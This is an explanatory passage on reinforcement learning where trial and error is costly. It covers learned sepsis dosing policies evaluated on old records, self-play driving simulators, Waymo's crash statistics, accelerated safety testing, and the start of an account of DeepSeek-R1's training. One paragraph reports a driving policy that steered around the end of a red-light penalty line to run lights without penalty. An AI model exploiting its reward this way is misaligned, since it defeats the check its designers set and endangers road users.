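A designer can accept some collisions while a warehouse robot learns, but no hospital would let a program learn by experimenting with patients' drug doses. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids through a drip and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doses vary widely among doctors.

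Suppose a program using ε-greedy exploration makes 20 dosing decisions per patient. With ε at 5 per cent, each patient gets an average of one random dose. The program also gets only one reward per patient, which may not arrive for 90 days. Hospitals run randomised trials, but these compare a few treatments that doctors already consider reasonable.

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from recorded data alone, as Dreamer 4 did with Minecraft. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare among the fields where live practice is expensive and dangerous. Dreamer 4's designers could test the resulting policy in a thousand live games, but a hospital has no equivalent way to test a treatment policy.

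### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt dates from 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step, and built the policy as follows:

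1. They grouped similar sets of measurements into 750 states.
2. They divided fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

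The AI Clinician uses a table rather than a neural network, so it is not deep reinforcement learning, but networks face the same difficulties with recorded data.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

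If we ignore the discount factor, those two values correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. That would be a very large improvement. According to the same paper, every attempt to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

### Doses that doctors rarely give

If 70 per cent of patients in a certain state survive when given an unusual dose, and the records contain only three such patients, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three survived. A simple average would then give the dose the maximum value of 100. A table with 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 entries, so some will be overestimated by chance. Choosing the action with the highest value in each state favours these overestimates, as it does in DQN. A neural network can also assign a high value to a dose that nobody has tried. In live training, the agent would try the dose and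 correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot, so the error remains.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar policies on the Boston data and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm learned to favour minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried for them.

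Dropping rare transitions, as the AI Clinician does, is one protection. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a penalty to the training of the value function, which minimises

α·( E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)] ) + ½·E_D[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The last term is ordinary Q-learning on the recorded data D. The bracket before it lowers the values of actions that the learned policy π would choose and raises the values of actions in the records. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. For a table of values, the solution of each update is

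Q(s, a) = target − α·( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

where b(a|s) is how often doctors chose that action. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 2 per cent of patients in some state, while the learned policy would give it to half of them. With α at 1, the penalty is 0.5/0.02 − 1, or 24 points. If the other half would get the usual dose, which doctors gave 98 per cent of the time, its value rises by half a point. Targets of 60 for the high dose and 45 for the usual one become 36 and 45.5, and the policy moves back towards the usual dose.

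Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very probably no higher than its true value. On many benchmark tasks, their method earned two to five times the return of earlier ones. But it may also reject a rare treatment that is better. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to steroid doses, again using only past records.

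### Judging a new policy on old records

The records show what happened under the doctors' policy, and researchers need to know what would have happened under another one. Estimating this is called *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

V = (1/N) · Σ w_n·R_n, with w_n = Π π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t)

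Here N is the number of patients, R_n is the return for patient n, and Π multiplies the ratios for all of that patient's decisions. Suppose the new policy recommends a single dose at each decision, and a patient received the recommended dose at all three of their decisions. If doctors choose those doses 80, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, the patient's weight is 1/(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25), or 10, so this patient counts as ten. A patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation even once gets a weight of zero.

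Very few matches remain when treatment is long. The table is calculated for 20,000 patients with 20 decisions each, assuming that the chance of agreement is the same at every decision and independent of the other decisions.

| Agreement per decision | Records that match throughout |
|---|---|
| 99% | 16,400 |
| 95% | 7,200 |
| 90% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 230 |
| 70% | 16 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

A policy that usually selects the same treatments as doctors is fairly easy to evaluate but can't improve much on their decisions, and there is almost no data to support one that selects very different treatments.

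Gottesman and colleagues found that, of their 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version of the method, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. They also assumed that the policy would choose a dose other than its recommended one 1 per cent of the time, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. With that 1 per cent spread evenly over the other 24 doses, a single mismatch still makes a record's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a match on an equally common dose would.

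The matching patients can also make a bad policy look good. In one of the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither. Plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses was no more reliable. Patients seemed to do best when doctors followed the learned policy, but a policy that recommended random doses produced much the same curve.

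Predicting outcomes with a learned model of the patients avoids the shortage of matches, but the model can be wrong. In the same study, the learned policy's estimated value under such a model was about 70, although saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 at the usual length of stay.

### Why sicker patients get more treatment

More records would reduce the effect of luck, but they would not remove *confounding*, which arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a drug might lower mortality from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 8 per cent in mild ones. Doctors see 1,000 patients of each kind and give the drug to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 368 die, compared with 140 of the 1,000 untreated. If the records do not show severity, an algorithm will learn to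 withhold the drug, even though it lowers mortality in both groups.

Conservative Q-learning does not solve this, because the drug is common in the data and patients who receive it really do have worse outcomes on average. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, therefore advise readers to ask whether the algorithm had all the information that doctors used, how many patients the evaluation effectively relies on, and whether the policy is likely to behave as intended on new patients. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's designers, co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one.

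Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were much harsher in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* They pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They then built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

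Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the average may look normal. The algorithm could then learn that patients with normal blood pressure should get vasopressors.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the critics had used a different model and different patients, and that one patient proves little. They agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy did not share this bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the doctors' decisions matched the policy's advice. They also said that the system was far from ready for clinical use and needed to be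 tested prospectively, on new patients.

The reply deals well with the single patient, but not with the shortage of patients whose treatment matched the learned policy. An action that doctors choose 20 per cent of the time is common enough to learn from, but only one patient in 3,125 would receive such actions five times in a row. A preference for vasopressors does not rule out bias either, because the evaluation still depends on the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy.

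### Starting vasopressin

More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. The patients had dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis and were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. The policy's only choice each hour is whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements, so the algorithm gets feedback before the patient leaves hospital.

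The policy was trained on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the patients in the test group, while doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

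The external test is impressively large, but its result is still an association. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it made care more likely to match the policy and death less likely, each by a factor of about 1.5. Such a factor is quite plausible, because the records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it. The link with mortality also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. When both the policy and the doctors chose vasopressin, they started it in the same hour for only 14 per cent of patients.

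In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. Randomised evidence also gives reason for caution. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that starting vasopressin earlier does not lower mortality in septic shock. This finding does not directly test the learned policy, which chooses when to start the drug for each patient. But the policy gives vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, and usually sooner, so it depends heavily on early vasopressin being useful.

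### What a trial would need

No randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy appears to have reported results by late 2026. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from June 2026, still calls for prospective evaluation of systems like the AI Clinician. The closest trials test simpler rules. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a comparison of a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which software randomly assigns patients to early or usual treatment. The pilot mainly tests whether the software can create two groups that start the drug at different times.

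Other intensive care research has the same gap. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a policy for ventilator settings developed and tested on the records of 4,296 adults. Patients whose care resembled its advice had 3.1 more days off the ventilator in the larger test group and 5.0 more in the smaller, but nobody had assigned them to that care.

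Before a trial, a hospital could run the policy silently, without showing doctors its advice. This would expose practical faults. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. Specialists could also look for dangerous recommendations. But a silent run cannot show whether patients would have done better with the advice, so the next step has to be a randomised trial in which doctors can overrule the policy and an independent committee can stop the trial.

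The number of patients needed in each half of the trial is roughly

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the advice. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 40 per cent of the external patients in the vasopressin study died. If the odds ratio of 0.81 were entirely due to the policy, mortality would fall to about 35 per cent, and the trial would need about 3,000 patients in total. If doctors followed the policy only half of the time and the benefit halved, it would need about 12,000. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 75,000. Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients would usually raise these numbers further.

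The trial could therefore need as many patients as the training did, or several times more. It would also measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors who use it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies this combination. It compares how often critical care physicians chose the treatment that experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI.

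A good trial result would apply most directly to the version of the policy tested, in hospitals like those in the trial. According to the 2019 guidelines, a policy may fail in another hospital, or in the same one a year later if standard treatment changes. Retraining on newer records could correct for such a change, but the retrained policy would be untested.

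## Self-driving cars, and the miles needed to show that they are safe

A self-driving car, like a treatment policy, needs experience to learn and then more experience to show that what it learned is safe. For driving, the second kind is now much harder to get. A program can collect thousands of years of simulated driving in ten days for a few thousand dollars. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of real miles before anyone can tell whether it has them less often than human drivers do.

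### Learning to drive among copies of itself

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without recordings of human driving. The policy learned through *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, as Go programs have done. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and gives each a destination. A single network with six million adjustable settings controls all of them.

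Each agent gains reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. The simulator draws the weights of these terms at random for each agent, so some drivers are cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. An agent observes its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to learn to cope with drivers it can't predict.

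Gigaflow runs 38,400 of these worlds at once on eight GPUs and produces 42 years of driving per hour. A full training run took just under ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the quoted price of less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, the run cost less than 8,000 dollars. Most of that driving was uneventful, so training discarded up to 80 per cent of the steps and kept those where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

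The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on the driving benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best specialised program on each, even though nuPlan and Waymax use scenes from real traffic and its training had included none. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

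In a longer test, copies of the policy drove every vehicle, with their settings adjusted for safety. The vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of non-stop driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who drive differently from them.

Many of the harder skills appeared only after 90 million kilometres or more, so the policy learns far less efficiently than a person. *CaRL* (2025) reports nearly the same score on nuPlan (93.1 against 93.8) from a thousandth of the data, but its simulator was slower, so the two projects needed similar amounts of computing. A million simulated kilometres costs 5 dollars, so using fewer of them saves little money in itself.

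Gigaflow also leaves out much of the work of driving. Its policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, with some noise, so it does not have to detect them in camera images. The policy has never driven a real car, so nobody knows how much the reality gap would reduce its performance.

### Traffic rules and self-play

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies for eight to ten days each on one GPU, with networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One policy collected 630 years of driving, and the other, which used a slower type of network, collected 57. They scored 30 and 29 points on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

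Some of the failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. The policy with 57 years of practice sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. About 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined were of this kind. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines running a light more strictly.

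The same policy had also learned to avoid other cars without learning who has priority. In 63 tests, a car on a side road and a car on the main road approached the same junction. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one test. Ignoring priority works when every car runs the same policy, but a person driving on the main road will expect the car on the side road to stop. When pedestrians were already walking over a crossing, the policy drove across in front of them in 15 per cent of tests.

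*SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. A small amount of human data can reduce the problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy that practised on 100 maps caused collisions at a rate of 28.9 per cent. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut the rate to 16.8 per cent, while three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent. Practising on more maps helped most, and a policy that used 10,000 maps and no human data had a rate of 3.2 per cent.

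### What reinforcement learning does at Waymo

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the largest fleet of driverless cars with published mileage. Reinforcement learning is only one part of its system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving program practises in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties based on how a second program, called the Critic, evaluates its behaviour.

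In the outer loop, the Critic picks out moments of poor driving from real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo then tests the revised driver in simulation and releases it only after a safety review.

The driver also depends on a lot of other learning. Waymo trains large models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them and run fast enough for use in a car. One component, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, helps with unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. In earlier years, Waymo relied heavily on recordings of human driving.

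A separate program in the car checks every planned path before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this program can overrule a path that breaks a physical limit or traffic law or risks a collision, much like the shields in the Safety Gym section. The cars also use detailed maps, lidar and radar, and can ask a person at a remote centre for advice. Waymo does not say in either post how much of the driver's skill comes from reinforcement learning, so its safety record, which reflects the whole system, is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

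### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails with probability p in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is only 5 per cent, a clean run of n miles is good evidence that the true failure rate is below p. The number of miles this takes follows from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Rearranging the result gives the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A robot therefore needs about 2,100 attempts without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in 700. The rule is less accurate when n is small. After ten trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

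The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car with a failure rate of at least 3/n per mile would complete n miles without a failure no more than 5 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which is doubtful if the software or the roads change.

*Driving to Safety*, written by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND in 2016, is the best-known use of the rule for driving. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

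A single death during the test would raise the distance needed to support the same conclusion to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.

Even a clean run over 275 million miles shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. To show that they are better, the number of miles needed is roughly

n = λ₁ · ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁) )²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The test requires 11 billion miles if the cars have 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and 215 billion if they have 5 per cent fewer, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

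Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and for all reported crashes:

| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
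| A real improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car's safety in terms of deaths and injuries before it went on sale.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the reductions it publishes.

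| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small number of crashes, but chance cannot explain the difference between Waymo's three serious crashes and the human figure of 58. If the human figure is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

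The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

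Waymo's results therefore do not depend only on its own analysis, although both studies use the crash reports and mileage it supplies. Waymo also collected its miles in a different way from the one Kalra and Paddock considered. It was carrying passengers at the time, so much of the evidence came after the cars were in service.

### How fair is the comparison?

Robotaxi companies have to report many bumps that a human driver would ignore, while people leave around half of their crashes unreported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that driverless crash data are much harder to sort than human data. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and counted 22 per cent of them. A stricter or looser judgement would have changed the result, though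 Waymo's crash rate would have had to triple to match the human rate.

Waymo avoids some of this difficulty by concentrating on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, but it still has to raise the human benchmark to account for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

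Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes, but it makes the result depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) than in Phoenix (0.56). But its reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in Phoenix) because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high.

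Electrek stresses that the IIHS comparison is with an average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a careful driver may reasonably want a higher standard. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those newer cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

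The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. None of these objections seems large enough to explain an 80 per cent reduction, but they are good reasons not to trust the exact percentages.

### Serious injuries first, deaths later

Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, roughly twenty times the national death rate. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than those drivers. Waymo has driven nineteen times that distance.

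Deaths are much harder to judge. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time, so even a very good record could be luck. Waymo therefore includes deaths in its other categories but does not compare them separately.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo's driverless cars have also been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A statistical comparison with human drivers has to include that crash, because the human figures also include drivers whose stopped cars were hit, but it is little evidence of how well the Waymo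 drove.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer may take much less time than the RAND figures suggest. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet, and their reduction in injuries is far larger than 20 per cent. If their death rate is 80 per cent lower than that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give Waymo a better than 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below the human average. At 4 million miles a week, its cars would reach that total around the end of 2027. If the true reduction is only 20 per cent, the same fleet would need more than 50 years.

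Until then, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo designed its cars to avoid all three. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths likely, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that people had, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

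### New software and new cities

The 271 million miles combine every version of the software that Waymo has used without a driver. Strictly speaking, the count should restart with each new version. Waymo argues that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of other safety systems, such as automatic braking.

Suppose a new version drives 40 million miles, which takes about ten weeks, without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have about eight such crashes over that distance, so this would be strong evidence that the new version is still safer than people, but hardly any evidence that it is as safe as the old version. At Waymo's past rate, we would expect 0.4 such crashes, and if the update had doubled that rate, we would expect 0.9, so the most likely number is zero in both cases. As the cars become safer, it takes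 longer to notice that an update has made them worse.

Waymo therefore has to approve updates mainly by other means, including simulation, checks of individual components and a formal safety case (a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). The road data then show whether that process has worked so far. Less serious crashes are more common, so they can give an earlier warning if they rise and fall with the serious ones.

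In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026, with 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so this could easily be luck. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says the consistency of Waymo's results across locations strengthens the conclusions.

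IIHS found more variation. In its data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where Waymo had just begun. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles. Waymo's success in five areas is decent evidence that its cars will be safe in a sixth with similar roads and weather, but poor evidence for Minneapolis in January, because none of the five gets much snow. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

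Evidence about Waymo does not apply to other companies. Electrek reported in July 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision. Even if they had never crashed, the rule of three would show only that their crash rate was below 7.9 per million miles, almost twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Companies must report their crashes to the US government but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them. IIHS concludes that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

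### Making rare dangers common

Almost every mile of a road test is uneventful, so most of the testing time reveals little about crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues showed how to test a car in much more dangerous traffic and still estimate its crash rate in ordinary traffic. They reweighted the results using importance sampling, which researchers also use to evaluate a treatment policy from old patient records.

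Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters on the road, and the self-driving car crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters. A tester who doesn't know this rate sets up a simulation in which half of all encounters include a dangerous cut-in. The tester then weights each result by the probability of the other car's behavior on the road, divided by its probability in the simulation.

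| Other car | Natural probability | Test probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in dangerously | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Drives normally | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 |

In 1,000 test encounters there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the raw crash rate is 5 per cent. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 gives 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or one crash in 100,000 encounters, which is the true rate. If the car had also crashed during normal encounters, each of those crashes would have counted as two. Ordinary traffic would take about five million encounters to produce 50 crashes, so the test is 5,000 times faster.

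On a longer drive, the other cars make many decisions, and the ratios for these decisions are multiplied together. With patient records, such products left almost no usable cases. Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all of the time, which gives a ratio close to 1. They make a single car behave dangerously at a few selected moments.

A neural network learns to identify those moments. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning could not train a network to cause crashes in the researchers' simulator, because nearly all of its data came from situations with no danger. The researchers removed those steps and joined up the remaining ones. In one experiment this discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps, and the network then learned the task. Gigaflow's filter follows a similar principle but discards less.

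In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in about one in 300 of the dangerous tests, compared with one in 6 million tests in natural traffic. After reweighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching a precision of 30 per cent took 91,000 dangerous tests on average, while natural traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on a physical road while its computer received simulated traffic, so a crash with another vehicle harmed nobody. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, which makes the method about 100,000 times faster.

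On average, the method gives the same answer as a very long test in the researchers' model of natural traffic, so it is unbiased only relative to that model. The model is built from recordings of real driving, and any error in it carries over to the estimate. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, and more tests would not reveal the mistake. The most dangerous manoeuvres also have the fewest recordings, so their probabilities are the least certain.

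The test traffic must also include every kind of event that could cause a crash. If it leaves out something that happens on real roads, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, no weight can correct for that. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, roadworks or faulty traffic lights. They expect that the method could cover these with enough data.

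Accelerated tests may be more reliable for comparing two versions of the software than for estimating an absolute crash rate, because an error in the traffic model affects both versions, often in the same direction. Thousands of dangerous encounters in these tests could also reveal a decline in safety that would not show up in 40 million road miles.

Developers are trying to make simulated driving more realistic. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. Raquel Urtasun, founder of the self-driving company Waabi, says in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that its simulator has a realism score of 99.7 per cent, based on how similarly the same driver behaves in simulation and on the road. Regulators may eventually accept simulated driving tests, and Urtasun thinks companies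 should first have to prove that their simulators are realistic. A high average score would not be enough to prove this, because a simulator could match ordinary driving almost perfectly and still get rare fatal encounters wrong.

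## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Companies first *pretrain* the model on trillions of tokens of existing text. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises.

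A wrong answer to a maths problem does no damage, and thousands of copies of a model can practise at once. But a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get only a pass or a fail. As companies train models on longer tasks, the models must do more work for each result.

### Sixteen attempts at each problem

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training in unusual detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and an episode is one attempt at a question. The training of their first version, R1-Zero, repeats four steps:

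1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. A separate reward encourages the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
4. An update makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

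The comparison in step 3 is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

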